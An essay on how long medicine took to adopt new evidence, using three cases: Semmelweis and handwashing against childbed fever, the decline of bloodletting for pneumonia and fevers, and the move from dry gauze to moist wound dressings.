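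Even sympathetic doctors misunderstood Semmelweis. James Young Simpson, the leading obstetrician in Edinburgh, first took the theory for the familiar British doctrine of contagion and was caustic about it. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a notice of January 1852, called his evidence "overwhelming testimony" that the disease passed from patient to patient, though his main point had been about infection from corpses. *Ignaz Semmelweis*, a 2020 article, points out that his friends added to the confusion by telling people about the corpses and leaving out the living sources, which gave critics an excuse to ignore him.

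Semmelweis could have corrected all this by publishing, but for years he hardly did. He said he had an "innate aversion" to writing. Hebra wrote the first two reports, and Josef Škoda, another Viennese professor, lectured on the work in 1849 after Semmelweis had declined to. Semmelweis's book, published in 1860 but dated 1861, has more than 500 pages, many of them attacks on his critics.

To accept the theory, a doctor also had to accept that his own hands had killed patients. Semmelweis said that his had. Gustav Michaelis, a professor in Kiel, introduced the wash and saw deaths fall, but then took his own life, tormented by the deaths he might have prevented (Lepenos, Sanoudou and colleagues, 2024, *Louis Pasteur (1822–1895), Ignaz Semmelweis (1818–1865), Joseph Lister (1827–1912)*). In Vienna, Semmelweis made the blame public by having the names of the attending student and midwife posted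 above each mother's bed.

Politics in Vienna also worked against Semmelweis. Klein held his chair by imperial appointment, and no one in the hospital could overrule him. Škoda persuaded the faculty to set up a commission to check the results, but it left Klein out. Klein protested, the ministry stepped in, and the commission never began work. Klein then refused to extend Semmelweis's contract when it ran out in March 1849. Being Hungarian probably counted against Semmelweis, because Hungary had just risen against the Habsburgs. He left for Budapest in 1850 and died in an asylum in 1865.

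### The popular story

The familiar story of Semmelweis took shape long after his death. In it, he proved his case, jealous colleagues drove him out, and mothers kept dying because doctors would not wash their hands. Loudon dates the revival of Semmelweis's reputation to a Hungarian doctor's 1887 paper. A review of a new biography, *Semmelweiss* (1910), described him as a pioneer whom nearly all continental obstetricians had treated as a heretic.

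Writers on psychology and management now use the term "Semmelweis reflex", which Relias Media's *The Short, Unhappy Life of Ignaz Semmelweis* defines as the tendency to reject new evidence because it contradicts established norms.

Loudon's history undercuts the example behind the term "Semmelweis reflex". He calls Semmelweis's observations original and astute, but most of what was said about him in the twentieth century "sheer nonsense". Semmelweis was not the first to find that childbed fever was contagious, and he did not abolish it. "Reflex" is also a poor description of the first replies to him, since Levy and Klein gave reasons, one of which fitted the data. It better describes some later critics, such as the Berlin pathologist Rudolf Virchow, who was still blaming the weather for the disease in 1858.

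Historians disagree about how many doctors washed their hands despite rejecting the theory. Lynøe and colleagues write that many clinicians in Europe rejected the theory but adopted the chlorine wash, and the 2020 article says that opponents used the method in private. Paul Dubois, one of the highest medical authorities in France, told the Paris Academy of Medicine in 1858 that the doctrine was wrong but that doctors should still take precautions. Loudon, however, finds that the work had very little effect on obstetric practice. Without a count of hospitals, uptake can't be estimated from either view.

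Vienna's death rates offer some indirect evidence of whether doctors kept washing their hands. In 1854, 9.1 percent of patients in the doctors' clinic died, nearly as many as before chlorine washing began. Noakes and colleagues attribute this to doctors giving up the practice. Lynøe and colleagues say washing continued in principle but half-heartedly. The midwives' clinic complicates both accounts, because its death rate also rose, to 6.2 percent.

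Before 1847, the death rate in the doctors' clinic was nearly three times that in the midwives' clinic. In the ten years from 1849, the two rates were almost equal, and the midwives' clinic had the higher rate in four of those years. If the doctors had gone back to their old habits completely, the gap should have returned. More likely, they kept washing after autopsies at least some of the time, and something else raised deaths in both clinics, perhaps infection passing between living patients.

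American doctors disagreed for decades after Holmes about whether puerperal fever was contagious. Morris, in *On the Contagion of Puerperal Fever* (1855), called contagion a "much mooted question". Miller, in *Observations on Puerperal Fever*, told the Illinois medical society in 1864 that doctors still held and taught opposite opinions about it. In 1873 Vinnedge, in *Puerperal Fever*, thought leading doctors were no closer to agreement. In 1875 *The Contagion of Puerperal Fever* treated infection by the examining finger as something everyone in midwifery ought to know about.

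### Antisepsis arrives through surgery

Joseph Lister, professor of surgery in Glasgow, read Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation and reasoned that microorganisms were making wounds rot. In 1867 he published a method of killing them with carbolic acid. The death rate after his amputations fell from 45 to 15 percent. His method offended fewer people than Semmelweis's had. Lister concentrated on the air above the wound, as Lynøe and colleagues point out, and a surgeon who believed in miasma had no reason to object to cleaning the air. Lister denied that Semmelweis had inspired him, although some writers have claimed so. Loudon accepts that Lister had not heard of Semmelweis until long after establishing his own method.

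Obstetricians adopted the method from surgeons. Hilber (2021), in *Antiseptics leave the Clinic*, found that most maternity clinics introduced strict hygiene during the 1870s, and that they learned it from Lister rather than by rediscovering Semmelweis. In Prague, August Breisky and a colleague had cut the death rate from 2 to 0.5 percent by 1879. According to a talk printed in *Chicago Medical Society* (1889), none of the 785 women who gave birth in one Paris pavilion in 1883 died of childbed fever.

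Pasteur identified the streptococcus behind the disease only in 1879, after much of this had happened. In his 1877 textbook, Ludwig Kleinwächter called childbed fever contagious and admitted that nobody yet knew what made the decaying matter harmful. Obstetricians therefore did not need a full explanation to adopt the method. They had seen it work in surgery, and germs were by then at least a respectable idea.

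The law followed quickly in Austria. The province of Tyrol ordered its midwives to disinfect with carbolic acid in January 1878, the whole empire did the same that October, and a detailed instruction came in June 1881. Sweden and Denmark also acted in 1881, but Prussia waited until November 1888.

Most Austrian women gave birth at home, where midwives had trouble following the rules. Hilber quotes letters that midwives sent to their newspaper in 1887. One asked whether she really had to take disinfectant to every visit. Another could not buy carbolic acid because the law forbade the chemist to sell it to her without a prescription. A third wanted to know how to stop it cracking her hands. Many midwives were too poor to buy enough of it. A younger midwife reported that older colleagues were telling mothers it was humbug.

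Josef Späth, the Viennese professor who got the rules adopted, claimed to have accepted Semmelweis's theory in the 1860s, yet his 1869 midwifery textbook contained no instructions on disinfecting hands.

Much the same gap remained in Glasgow, Lister's own city, 32 years after he published. In *An Address on Aseptic Midwifery* (1899), Jardine told an audience at the maternity hospital that antisepsis had been a great success there, but that sepsis was "still far too common" in private practice.

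### How long was the lag?

Loudon dates routine antisepsis in obstetrics to the 1880s. The table shows the lag in years from each of six possible starting points to that end point and to two legal ones.

| Clock starts at | Austrian decree (1878) | Routine use (1880s) | Prussian instruction (1888) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gordon's treatise (1795) | 83 | 85–94 | 93 |
| Holmes's essay (1843) | 35 | 37–46 | 45 |
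| First report from Vienna (1847) | 31 | 33–42 | 41 |
| Semmelweis's book (1860) | 18 | 20–29 | 28 |
| Lister's method (1867) | 11 | 13–22 | 21 |
| Pasteur's streptococcus (1879) | −1 | 1–10 | 9 |

Gordon is a poor starting point for measuring the delay because he described one epidemic in one city, and the doctors who were slowest to act worked in other countries. The report of 1847 is a little early, since a careful reader could still have attributed the results to chance. The best candidates for a landmark study are the 21 months of results that Semmelweis had by early 1849 and the book in which he set them out in 1860. The Austrian decree came 29 years after the first date and 18 years after the second, and the Prussian instruction came 39 and 28 years after them.

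These lags all end when a rule was made or when hospitals changed their practice. Khan and colleagues ended the lags for the cancer practices at 50% uptake, but nobody can say when half of all mothers had an attendant with disinfected hands. The lag for home births is censored, meaning that its end was not observed. Austria did not even record childbed fever as a separate cause of death until 1895.

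Disbelief explains only part of the lag. Late publication accounts for up to eleven years of it, and the midwives of 1887 mostly needed money, supplies and training.

### Hand hygiene today

Hospitals now accept that staff should clean their hands. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued its first formal hand hygiene guidelines in the 1970s, and by the early 2000s experts preferred alcohol rubs to soap. *Preventing sepsis in healthcare* (Pittet and Allegranzi, 2018) reports that by 2018 more than 20,000 health facilities in over 179 countries had registered for a yearly hand hygiene campaign run by the World Health Organization (WHO).

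Observers measure compliance with hand hygiene rules by standing in wards and counting how often staff clean their hands when required. The WHO's 2009 guidelines report average compliance of about 39 percent across such studies, with individual studies ranging from 5 to 89 percent. The true figures are probably lower, since people wash more when somebody is watching. Staff can therefore skip hand cleaning most of the time even in a hospital where doctors know why it matters and the rules require it. How long medicine took to adopt hand hygiene depends on whether adoption means knowing the reason for it, requiring it or doing it, and the answers differ by more than a century.

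Pittet and Allegranzi write that hand hygiene alone can halve hospital infections. They cite a Geneva programme led by Pittet, in which bedside posters and bottles of alcohol rub helped to raise compliance from 48 percent in 1994 to 66 percent in 1997. The share of patients with a hospital infection fell from 16.9 to 9.9 percent by 1998. This drop of about two-fifths, in a single hospital with no control group, does not fully support their claim. Nurses and nursing assistants accounted for most of the improvement, while compliance among doctors was still poor 150 years after Semmelweis introduced handwashing with chlorine on his ward.

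## The abandonment of bloodletting

Bloodletting is the usual example of a practice that doctors were slow to stop. For centuries they drained blood from sick people by opening a vein with a small blade called a lancet or by applying leeches. In the 1820s the Paris doctor Pierre Louis studied bleeding by counting patients, but he went on recommending it for some of them. Some of the doctors who gave it up did so for reasons that had little to do with him. These facts complicate the familiar story that Louis showed bleeding did not work and his colleagues ignored him for decades.

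### Why bleeding made sense

Ancient doctors thought of illness as an imbalance between four bodily fluids, or humours, and treated it by removing some of whichever was in excess. According to *The history of bloodletting*, bleeding became more important when Galen, the Roman Empire's most influential physician, ranked blood first among the four. By the early nineteenth century, doctors talked more about heat. They thought a feverish or inflamed body had too much of it and that draining blood removed some. Carter's *The Decline of Therapeutic Bloodletting and the Collapse of Traditional Medicine* describes an English medical encyclopedia, first published in 1830, that recommended this cooling treatment for about two-thirds of the diseases in its index, including acne, cancer and hiccups.

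Doctors could also see bleeding work. Warner (1980) explains in *Therapeutic Explanation and the Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy* that in a patient with a high fever, it slowed the pulse, lowered the temperature, calmed delirium and brought sleep. It also eased breathing in people with pneumonia for a while. The benefits came quickly, and if the patient died days later, the disease was an obvious explanation.

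Many patients recovered regardless of what their doctors did. In July 1824, a French sergeant was stabbed through the chest in single combat and fainted from blood loss. His doctors removed another 90 ounces in the first day, more than half the blood in a healthy body. By the time he left hospital in October, they had taken 170 ounces and applied 72 leeches. The chief physician concluded that the bleeding had saved his life.

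Some doctors at the time saw that recoveries after bleeding did not show that bleeding helped. A speaker quoted in *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* pointed out that uncomplicated pneumonia rarely kills an otherwise healthy person, treated or not. Finding out whether bleeding helped required comparing patients who were bled with patients who were not.

### What Louis found

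François Broussais, the leading French authority on fevers in the 1820s, taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and he treated them with leeches on the skin nearby. Louis doubted this. From his case records at La Charité, a Paris hospital, he picked out 77 people who had been healthy until they caught pneumonia. He compared patients bled early in the illness with those bled later, because all of them had been bled, by lancet or leeches, and he had no unbled group. He published the results in an article in 1828 and expanded it into a book in 1835. The figures below are from Alfredo Morabia's *The bloodletting controversy*, in the James Lind Library.

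| | First bled on days 1–4 | First bled on days 5–9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 41 | 36 |
| Average age | 41 | 38 |
| Died | 44% | 25% |
| Length of illness | 3 days shorter on average | |

Louis called the difference in deaths "startling and apparently absurd". He noticed that the patients bled on the first day included many more people over fifty, which would have raised their death rate. He also checked whether the patients bled late had been less ill to begin with, and found no sign of it. In Morabia's reanalysis, the difference in deaths is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

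Grouping patients by when they were first bled also biases the comparison. A patient first bled on day 7 must still have been alive and ill by then, while anyone who died or recovered in the first four days could only be in the early group. Even if bleeding did nothing, the early group would therefore tend to have more deaths and shorter illnesses, which is the pattern Louis found. The bias may be small, since few people die or recover from pneumonia that soon, but it affects both of his main results.

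Louis concluded that bleeding was useful within "narrow limits". He wrote that doctors should not neglect it when a severe inflammation affected an important organ, because it shortened the illness, and he thought the lancet worked better than leeches. He also made the stronger claim that bleeding had no appreciable influence on the progress of disease. *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (Brabin, 2021) reports that he based this claim mainly on patients with skin infections and tonsillitis. A doctor who followed Louis's advice on pneumonia would have bled fewer patients but still bled the worst cases.

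### Dietl and the hospital statistics

Józef Dietl, a doctor in Vienna, did have patients whom nobody had bled. His book on the subject, *Der Aderlass in der Lungenentzündung*, came out in 1849, and an American editorial of 1852, *Treatment of Pneumonitis, Etc*, passed on these figures for pneumonia:

| Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleeding | 85 | 17 | 20% |
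| Tartar emetic, a drug that causes vomiting | 106 | 22 | 21% |
| Waiting, without active treatment | 189 | 14 | 7% |

The editorial repeated another journal's objections that nobody knew whether the patients in each group were old or young, well or badly fed, or suffering from the same type of pneumonia. Because Dietl did not assign treatments by chance, these are also the main reasons the comparison would not count as a fair trial today. The American editor concluded that most people with pneumonia recover without active treatment and that it is better to bleed nobody than to bleed everybody, but that a doctor with good judgement should still bleed some.

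Dietl later reported on 750 more patients treated without bleeding from 1847 to 1850, of whom 69 (9 percent) died. He had no bled patients to compare them with because, according to *Of Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1853), his hospital had not bled anyone for pneumonia since 1844. He admitted that without bleeding the patients' struggle for breath was almost intolerable, but thought their rapid convalescence made up for it.

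Figures from another hospital, in Leipzig, favoured bloodletting. Wunderlich's *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* reported that 3 of 47 patients bled with the lancet had died (6 percent), compared with 13 of the 76 who lost no blood at all (17 percent). Perhaps the Leipzig doctors avoided bleeding their frailest patients. A paper summarised in *The Experience of Various Kinds of Treatment in Pneumonia* (1855) had already found that death rates across some 7,000 cases ranged from 3 to 31 percent and depended heavily on age, sex and other illnesses, so differences between patients could easily produce such a result.

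Brabin has since pooled the figures from European hospitals and one American hospital for about 1820 to 1863. Of 2,648 bled patients, 19.9 percent died, compared with 12.8 percent of 3,486 who were not bled. Most of that gap comes from the Edinburgh Royal Infirmary. Without its patients, the rates are 14.6 and 13.2 percent.

The largest comparison within a single hospital comes from Stockholm, where Magnus Huss treated 1,040 pneumonia patients with bloodletting from 1840 to 1847 and 1,576 without it from 1848 to 1855. The death rate fell from 11.5 to 10.2 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

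Nobody has ever run a randomised trial of bleeding for pneumonia. Brabin speculates that removing a moderate amount of blood early could help some patients by depriving bacteria of iron. Doctors were probably right to stop, because large bleedings weaken people who are already ill, but they stopped without the kind of trial that medical reversals are usually based on.

### Hamilton's army trial

In an 1816 thesis, the military surgeon Alexander Lesassier Hamilton described a trial with a much better design. He wrote that during the Peninsular War he and two colleagues took 366 sick soldiers in turn, so that each treated a third. Hamilton and one colleague never bled their patients, and lost four and two of them respectively. The third surgeon did bleed his patients, and 35 died. If each surgeon had 122 soldiers, the death rate was 29 percent with bleeding and 2.5 percent without.

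The trial may never have taken place. Hamilton's biographer, Lisa Rosner, calls it "almost certainly a fabrication", and his very detailed diaries do not mention it. Iain Milne and Iain Chalmers defend him in the James Lind Library's *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting*. They point out that the colleague he names did serve in the war, and that Hamilton's superiors praised his hospital administration. They also argue that such an obsessive record keeper was the sort of person who would run a careful trial, but that makes it harder to explain why his diaries omit it. The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Hamilton's bled soldiers died about twelve times as often as the others, while in the pooled pneumonia figures bled patients died only about one and a half times as often.

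Who is right hardly matters for measuring a lag, because doctors could not have been slow to act on a result they had never heard of. Hamilton put the trial at the end of a thesis with a Latin title, and it came to light only after an archivist catalogued his papers in 1987.

### How the practice declined

Edinburgh doctors took up heavy bleeding and dropped it within about fifteen years, and Warner traces both changes to the fevers they were treating. When an epidemic of relapsing fever broke out in 1817, they first tried wine, cold water and sweating. These failed, and within a few months they were bleeding almost every fever patient. They did so again in the epidemic of 1826 to 1829, usually taking 20 to 24 ounces at a time, until the patient fainted.

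The next epidemic, in 1831, was typhus. Doctors began by bleeding patients as before, but these patients fainted after losing two or three ounces, so the doctors switched to nourishment and alcohol. Robert Christison, a physician at the Royal Infirmary, gave up bleeding for fever during that epidemic and later wrote that nobody had revived the practice.

The date when bleeding ended is less clear for pneumonia. Warner finds that bleeding for internal inflammations had also become rare by the mid-1850s. But Brabin lists 648 pneumonia patients at the Royal Infirmary between 1839 and 1849 as bled. If that label is right, doctors kept bleeding patients for pneumonia longer than for fever. Dietl's hospital had stopped the practice by 1844 and Huss's by 1848.

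Leeches stayed in use even longer. France imported 42 million in 1833, and imports were falling by the 1840s. But according to an old notice reprinted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plus besoin de sangsues*, about ten Paris dealers were each selling 300,000 to 400,000 leeches a month before 1870. Together they sold at least 36 million a year, close to the 1833 import figure, though some were exported. Public hospitals in Paris spent 80,000 francs on leeches in 1884. By the time of the notice, they were spending about 200 francs, and the one remaining dealer was selling 130,000 leeches a month.

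Textbooks were slower than hospitals to abandon bloodletting. William Osler's *The Principles and Practice of Medicine*, first published in 1892, recommended removing about half a litre of blood in pneumonia, and Brabin reports that the advice stayed in later editions until 1947. Thomas (2014) blames medical conservatism for the practice lasting so long. That may be too harsh on Osler's textbook, because its later editions advised bleeding to relieve pressure in the veins when pneumonia had caused heart failure, a much narrower use than cooling a fever.

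Abandoning bloodletting completely would have been a mistake, because it still has a few medical uses. Doctors remove blood to treat haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron, and polycythaemia vera, in which the body makes too many red blood cells. Surgeons sometimes use leeches to drain blood that has pooled in a reattached finger.

### The Edinburgh dispute

Edinburgh's doctors argued about bloodletting mostly after they had stopped doing it. In the early 1850s few of them bled patients often, but most still believed in the treatment. Many had bled patients heavily in their youth, as had the teachers they revered, and they did not want to tell the public that the treatment had been useless or harmful.

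William Alison, the senior figure among them, argued that doctors had been right to bleed patients and were also right to have stopped, because diseases had changed. In his view, fevers and inflammations before the 1830s had been of a strong type that needed bleeding, and since then they had been of a weak type in which patients could not tolerate it.

The theory had some basis, because typhus had replaced relapsing fever in 1831, although doctors at the time thought they were forms of the same disease. Alison had much less reason to extend the theory to pneumonia. Others suggested that human bodies had grown weaker and blamed tobacco, town life, tea and coffee, or the railways.

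One of Alison's arguments shows how someone can keep a belief despite evidence against it. Homoeopaths, who treated patients with extremely diluted remedies, did not bleed people with pneumonia, and their patients did surprisingly well. Alison accepted these results and took them as further proof that pneumonia had become milder.

John Hughes Bennett, a younger professor who had trained in France and Germany, rejected the whole theory in a lecture to students in 1855. If modern practice was right, he said, the old bleedings had been useless or harmful. The argument was most intense in 1857.

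Bennett's case against bleeding rested largely on laboratory work. He believed that in pneumonia new cells formed from tiny particles in the fluid that leaked from blood vessels, and that these cells helped to clear the lungs. He thought bleeding would starve the cells, so he gave his patients beef tea instead. The theory was wrong, since cells come only from other cells.

Bennett supported his position with hospital figures. Only 3 of the 115 pneumonia patients he treated without bleeding from 1849 to 1863 died (2.6 percent), compared with 34 percent of the 648 patients in the previous decade. But this drop in mortality was far larger than the one in Stockholm, so Bennett was probably treating a different mix of patients.

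### Whether evidence was the cause

Historians disagree about why bleeding declined. Carter quotes Joseph Agassi's 1969 view that doctors abandoned it only after somebody had "tested and refuted" the claim that it helped. Carter himself says they dropped it within a generation, with little debate, as medicine's ideas of disease and its place in society changed. Brabin partly credits the death rates that hospitals published after Louis. Warner shows that in Edinburgh, practice changed before theory did.

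The order of events counts against Agassi, at least for fever. Edinburgh doctors stopped bleeding fever patients because the patients fainted, four years before Louis's book appeared. Dietl's hospital had stopped bleeding patients for pneumonia five years before his book. Morabia finds the effect of Louis's work on practice hard to assess, partly because Broussais's theories had already lost support by 1835.

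New theories of disease do not explain the start of the decline in Edinburgh either, because Bennett published his challenge more than twenty years after doctors there had begun to bleed patients less. He may have helped to end the practice, since he was willing to call for stopping it completely, which Alison's followers could not do without giving up their own theory.

Rival treatments probably mattered more than either side admitted. A doctor who stopped bleeding patients in 1831 could give alcohol and nourishment instead, and later Bennett could offer beef tea. The homoeopaths accidentally showed that patients could do well with almost no treatment. Statistics may also have played a role in the 1840s and 1850s, when hospitals published death rates and doctors argued about them.

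To credit evidence with a change in practice, a historian needs to show that use of a treatment fell after the evidence appeared, that doctors knew about the evidence, and, hardest of all, that use would not have fallen anyway. For modern drugs, monthly prescription records can help with the last of these because they show whether a decline began or sped up after a trial, but nobody has comparable records for bloodletting.

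The table shows the years from three possible landmark studies to four possible endpoints.

| Clock starts at | Dietl's hospital has stopped (1844) | Bleeding rare in Edinburgh (about 1855) | Paris hospitals still buying leeches (1884) | Osler's textbook advice ends (1947) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Louis's article (1828) | 16 | 27 | more than 56 | 119 |
| Louis's book (1835) | 9 | 20 | more than 49 | 112 |
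| Dietl's book (1849) | −5 | 6 | more than 35 | 98 |

The estimates of about a century are the least defensible because they rest on a narrow recommendation in one textbook, which doesn't establish ordinary practice. The leech figures are better evidence that bleeding persisted, but doctors may have used some of the leeches for conditions that neither Louis nor Dietl had studied. For lancet bleeding in pneumonia, the defensible range is about 6 to 27 years. The low end is the better estimate of how long doctors took to respond to evidence, since Dietl compared bleeding with waiting and Louis never told doctors to stop bleeding patients.

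Even the 6-year gap is an adoption lag only if Edinburgh doctors stopped bleeding patients because of Dietl's figures or others like them, and most of the decline there may have come earlier. Recording bloodletting as a 27-year delay in accepting Louis's findings would count years in which doctors were partly following his advice.

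## Moist dressings for wounds

Most doctors and nurses in 1962 believed that a wound should dry out and form a scab. That year, Winter's landmark study, *Formation of the Scab and the Rate of Epithelization of Superficial Wounds*, reported that shallow wounds in pigs grew new skin faster when no dry scab formed over them. Fifty years later, the review *Advances in Wound Healing* (2012) still described plain gauze, which tends to dry a wound, as the most common dressing in hospitals.

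The apparent lag is more than half a century, but the pig experiment covered only one kind of wound, and companies later sold moist dressings for many others.

### Why a dry wound seemed better

Gauze soaks up fluid, dries the wound and sticks to the scab. Daunton notes in *A history of materials and practices* that people saw the drying as an advantage until recently, because they thought dry wounds healed best. Knudsen and Snitker (1969), in *Wound Healing Under Plastic-Coated Pads*, quote a manufacturer that was still advertising dryness in the 1960s: "Keeps wounds dry without sticking and speeds healing."

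Surgeons had long known that dry gauze had drawbacks. During the First World War, the American Expeditionary Forces' *Circulars, Bulletins and Reports Issued from the Office of the Chief Surgeon* described it as the "practically universal" dressing for freshly cleaned wounds in forward hospitals. The gauze did not drain wounds as intended, and pulling it out was extremely painful and caused bleeding. Army surgeons did not object to moisture itself. They sometimes kept dressings wet with an antiseptic called Carrel-Dakin solution, but most of the time they had none of the solution.

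Much of this care lasted for decades. *Understanding the development of advanced wound care in the UK* (Madden and Stark, 2019) quotes a wound specialist who had listened to a historian describe nursing in that war. The specialist said that all of it, apart from one piece of equipment, was "alive and well" in 1979.

### The pig experiment

Winter made shallow wounds in the skin of young domestic pigs, left some open to the air and covered others with polyethylene film. He then measured how quickly the epidermis, the outermost layer of skin, grew back. According to later accounts, it grew back up to 50 percent faster under the film. At the full 50 percent, a wound that would have closed in 12 days would close in 8.

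A wound this shallow leaves the lower parts of the hair follicles and sweat ducts in place, so new skin can spread from them as well as from the edges. In the open air, the top of the exposed tissue dries out and a scab forms. New skin cells then have to grow down beneath the scab before they can spread across the wound. Under film, they can move straight across the moist surface. Winter also dried some wounds with a current of air, and these healed more slowly. According to *Some factors affecting skin and wound healing* (2006), blowing on a wound produces a scab in three hours instead of the usual 24, but more tissue dies.

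Hinman and Maibach tried the same comparison on people in *Effect of Air Exposure and Occlusion on Experimental Human Skin Wounds* (1963). They sliced horizontally through the top of the dermis, the layer under the epidermis. As in pigs, new skin covered the wounds faster under polyethylene than when they were left open to air.

Other researchers got different results. Zahir's *Effect of Scabs on the Rate of Epidermal Regeneration* (1963) described observations in guinea pigs that were "very different" from those in pigs. Knudsen and Snitker list several more experiments, which the table combines with their own from 1969.

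| Year | Wounds | Covering | Growth of new skin compared with no covering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | Punch wounds in guinea pigs | Petroleum jelly and other ointment bases | Slower |
| 1959 | Wounds in guinea pigs | Paraffin wax | Faster |
| 1962 | Shallow wounds in pigs | Polyethylene film | Faster |
| 1963 | Shallow wounds in people | Polyethylene film | Faster |
| 1967 | Ulcers with a poor blood supply | Gold leaf, aluminium foil or polyethylene film | Slower |
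| 1969 | Deep punch wounds in people | Plastic-coated pad | No significant difference |

Knudsen and Snitker suspected that the pads in the advertisement slowed healing, so they followed 52 small biopsy wounds in 47 patients. Patients kept the pad on if the wound was made on an even date and took it off after a day or two if the date was odd. The covered wounds took an average of 13.7 days to heal and the exposed ones 12.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

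The pads prevented a firm scab, so this was a fair test of whether scabs slow healing in wounds of that type. But the biopsies usually reached the fat, so they would have removed the follicles and ducts from which new skin spreads in a shallow wound, leaving it to spread only from the edges. The result therefore limits the scope of the pig finding more than it contradicts it.

The guinea pig results may have another explanation. Davis, Tam and Jozic (2026) point out in *Porcine Wound Models* that rodents close their wounds mainly by contraction, using a muscle under the skin that people largely lack. They also report that wound-healing results in pigs have matched human results about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 60 percent for mice and rats. A doctor in 1963 who trusted the pig results over the guinea pig results would have been right, but would not have had these figures.

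By the early 1980s, further pig experiments had confirmed that film speeds the healing of shallow wounds. *Effect of Occlusion and Semi-occlusion on Experimental Skin Wound Healing*, a review of controlled experiments, found that coverings that let no water vapour through helped animals about as often as they hindered them. All the bad results came from latex, which may irritate skin. Coverings that let some vapour escape were more reliable. They helped in all but one of the animal experiments, and the review found only benefits in people.

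Deep wounds also have to fill with new connective tissue, and moisture may not help with that. *Inhibition of Connective Tissue Formation in Dermal Wounds* (Ksander, Pratt and colleagues, 1990) found that vapour-permeable film dressings severely inhibited the formation of this tissue compared with leaving the wound open to the air.

### Earlier evidence

*Moist Wound Healing with Occlusive Dressings*, a 2001 review, traces the practice of covering wounds to 1615 BC. Bolton argues in *Common Nonsense* that Hippocrates and the ancient Egyptians knew the value of moist healing, and that myths then hid it for millennia. But Carver and Leigh (1992) say that Hippocrates's theory of humours encouraged doctors to let open wounds fill with pus. The ancient use of coverings doesn't show that anyone had compared covered wounds with open ones.

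Oscar Gilje did make such a comparison in 1948, and reported that leg ulcers healed much better under adhesive tape. His work had little effect on practice. Tape kept an ulcer moist but could not absorb the fluid it produced, and the absorbent materials of the time let the wound dry out. In 1958, researchers found that experimental blisters grew new skin faster if their roofs stayed on. Carver and Leigh date the modern idea of a dressing that creates good conditions for healing to this result, four years before the pig experiment.

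The 1962 finding was therefore counterintuitive to people who dressed wounds, but probably less so to the few researchers who had followed this work.

### Warmth, moisture and bacteria

Doctors had good reason to hesitate, because bacteria thrive in warm, moist places. Winter himself warned that a moist wound surface might be undesirable in patients because of the risk of infection, and Hinman and Maibach raised the same concern.

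In *Effect of prolonged occlusion on the microbial flora* (1978), the average bacterial count on volunteers' healthy skin rose from 180 per square centimetre to 4.5 million after five days under an airtight cover. Both before and after, 63 percent of the bacteria were staphylococci of a type that normally lives on skin. The result gave doctors little reassurance, though the experiment could not show whether such growth would infect a wound, because the volunteers' skin was unbroken.

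Studies of actual wounds were more reassuring. Knudsen and Snitker had rarely seen infection under their pads. *Effect of Occlusion and Semi-occlusion on Experimental Skin Wound Healing* reports that bacteria under a dressing seldom impair healing, and that infection is often less common in sealed wounds than in unsealed ones. *Effectiveness of Hydrocolloid Dressings for Treating Pressure Ulcers in Adult Patients*, a 2020 review, cites studies of more than 2,000 pressure ulcers in which infections were less common with hydrocolloids, a type of moist dressing, than with other treatments.

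Bolton cites infection rates for donor sites, the shallow wounds surgeons make when they take skin for a graft. The rate was 18 percent under gauze and 7.6 percent under other dressings. The second figure combines dressings that hold in moisture with several that hold in less, so the comparison is better evidence against gauze than for sealing wounds.

Gauze may do worse because nurses have to change it often, which exposes the wound, and because fluid can soak through it and let bacteria in. Large burns could be an exception to the case for keeping wounds moist. *Some factors affecting skin and wound healing* says that drying them quickly might be justified if it clearly prevented severe infections.

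The objection that moist dressings might increase infection was therefore strong in 1963 and much weaker thirty years later. Doctors who waited for infection data before covering patients' wounds were not irrational.

### New products and the people who promoted them

A doctor who accepted the pig results in 1962 had no suitable dressing to order. Polyethylene film kept a wound moist but, like Gilje's tape, absorbed nothing. Madden and Stark date the arrival of branded film dressings such as Opsite to the 1980s. Hydrocolloids absorb fluid and turn into a gel that keeps the wound moist. *Narrative Review of the Use of Hydrocolloids in Dermatology* reports that they went on sale in Britain in 1982, 20 years after the pig experiment, and in the United States in 1983. As with hybrid corn in Alabama, much of the delay came before anyone could buy the product.

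Manufacturers and nurses did the most to spread the idea in Britain. Madden and Stark report that the company that had funded Winter's research was the first to try to turn it into products. Manufacturers promoted their dressings to nurses, and conferences and journals grew up around them. Specialist "tissue viability" nurses appeared in the 1980s, and Britain had about 500 by 2004 and 800 by 2010. One recalled that new dressings were "popping up all over the place" and that nurses became experts on them overnight.

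Nurses had their own reasons to want the new dressings, which were easier to use and hurt patients less. One nurse said probably every practitioner in the room had "literally chiselled off dry gauze from a screaming patient."

Surgeons seldom saw this. A surgeon packs the wound in the operating theatre, and a nurse takes the packing out on the ward or at the patient's home. The vascular surgeon Peter Vowden told Madden and Stark's workshop that surgeons never see the consequences of what they put in.

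### How much gauze remained

*Wet-to-Dry Gauze Dressings* reports a survey, from about the early 2000s, of general surgeons in New Hampshire and Vermont. A wet-to-dry dressing is damp gauze that dries in the wound and pulls dead tissue away when a nurse removes it. The questionnaire described eight wounds and asked surgeons to choose one dressing for each from four kinds of gauze and four modern alternatives. It went to 127 surgeons, and 65 replied.

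| Answer | Surgeons (out of 65) |
| --- | --- |
| Chose gauze for every wound | 32 |
| Chose three or more modern alternatives | 13 |
| Chose wet-to-dry gauze for an open surgical wound with no dead tissue to remove | 30 |
| Had access to modern dressings | 49 |
| Thought modern dressings were cost-effective | 7 |

Gauze was the more popular choice for every wound except leg ulcers caused by poor circulation in the veins. Surgeons gave cost as the main reason for avoiding the alternatives. A modern dressing costs more to buy but may need changing only every one to three days, while some gauze dressings need changing twice a day. Nurses' time can easily cost more than the dressing, so a surgeon who compared only prices would have underestimated the cost of gauze.

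The survey covered only one part of the United States, and nearly half of the surgeons did not reply. It also recorded what surgeons would order, which was not always what patients got. The researchers interviewed nine specialist nurses, and most admitted changing orders from wet-to-dry to moist gauze, especially when they saw no debris in the wound.

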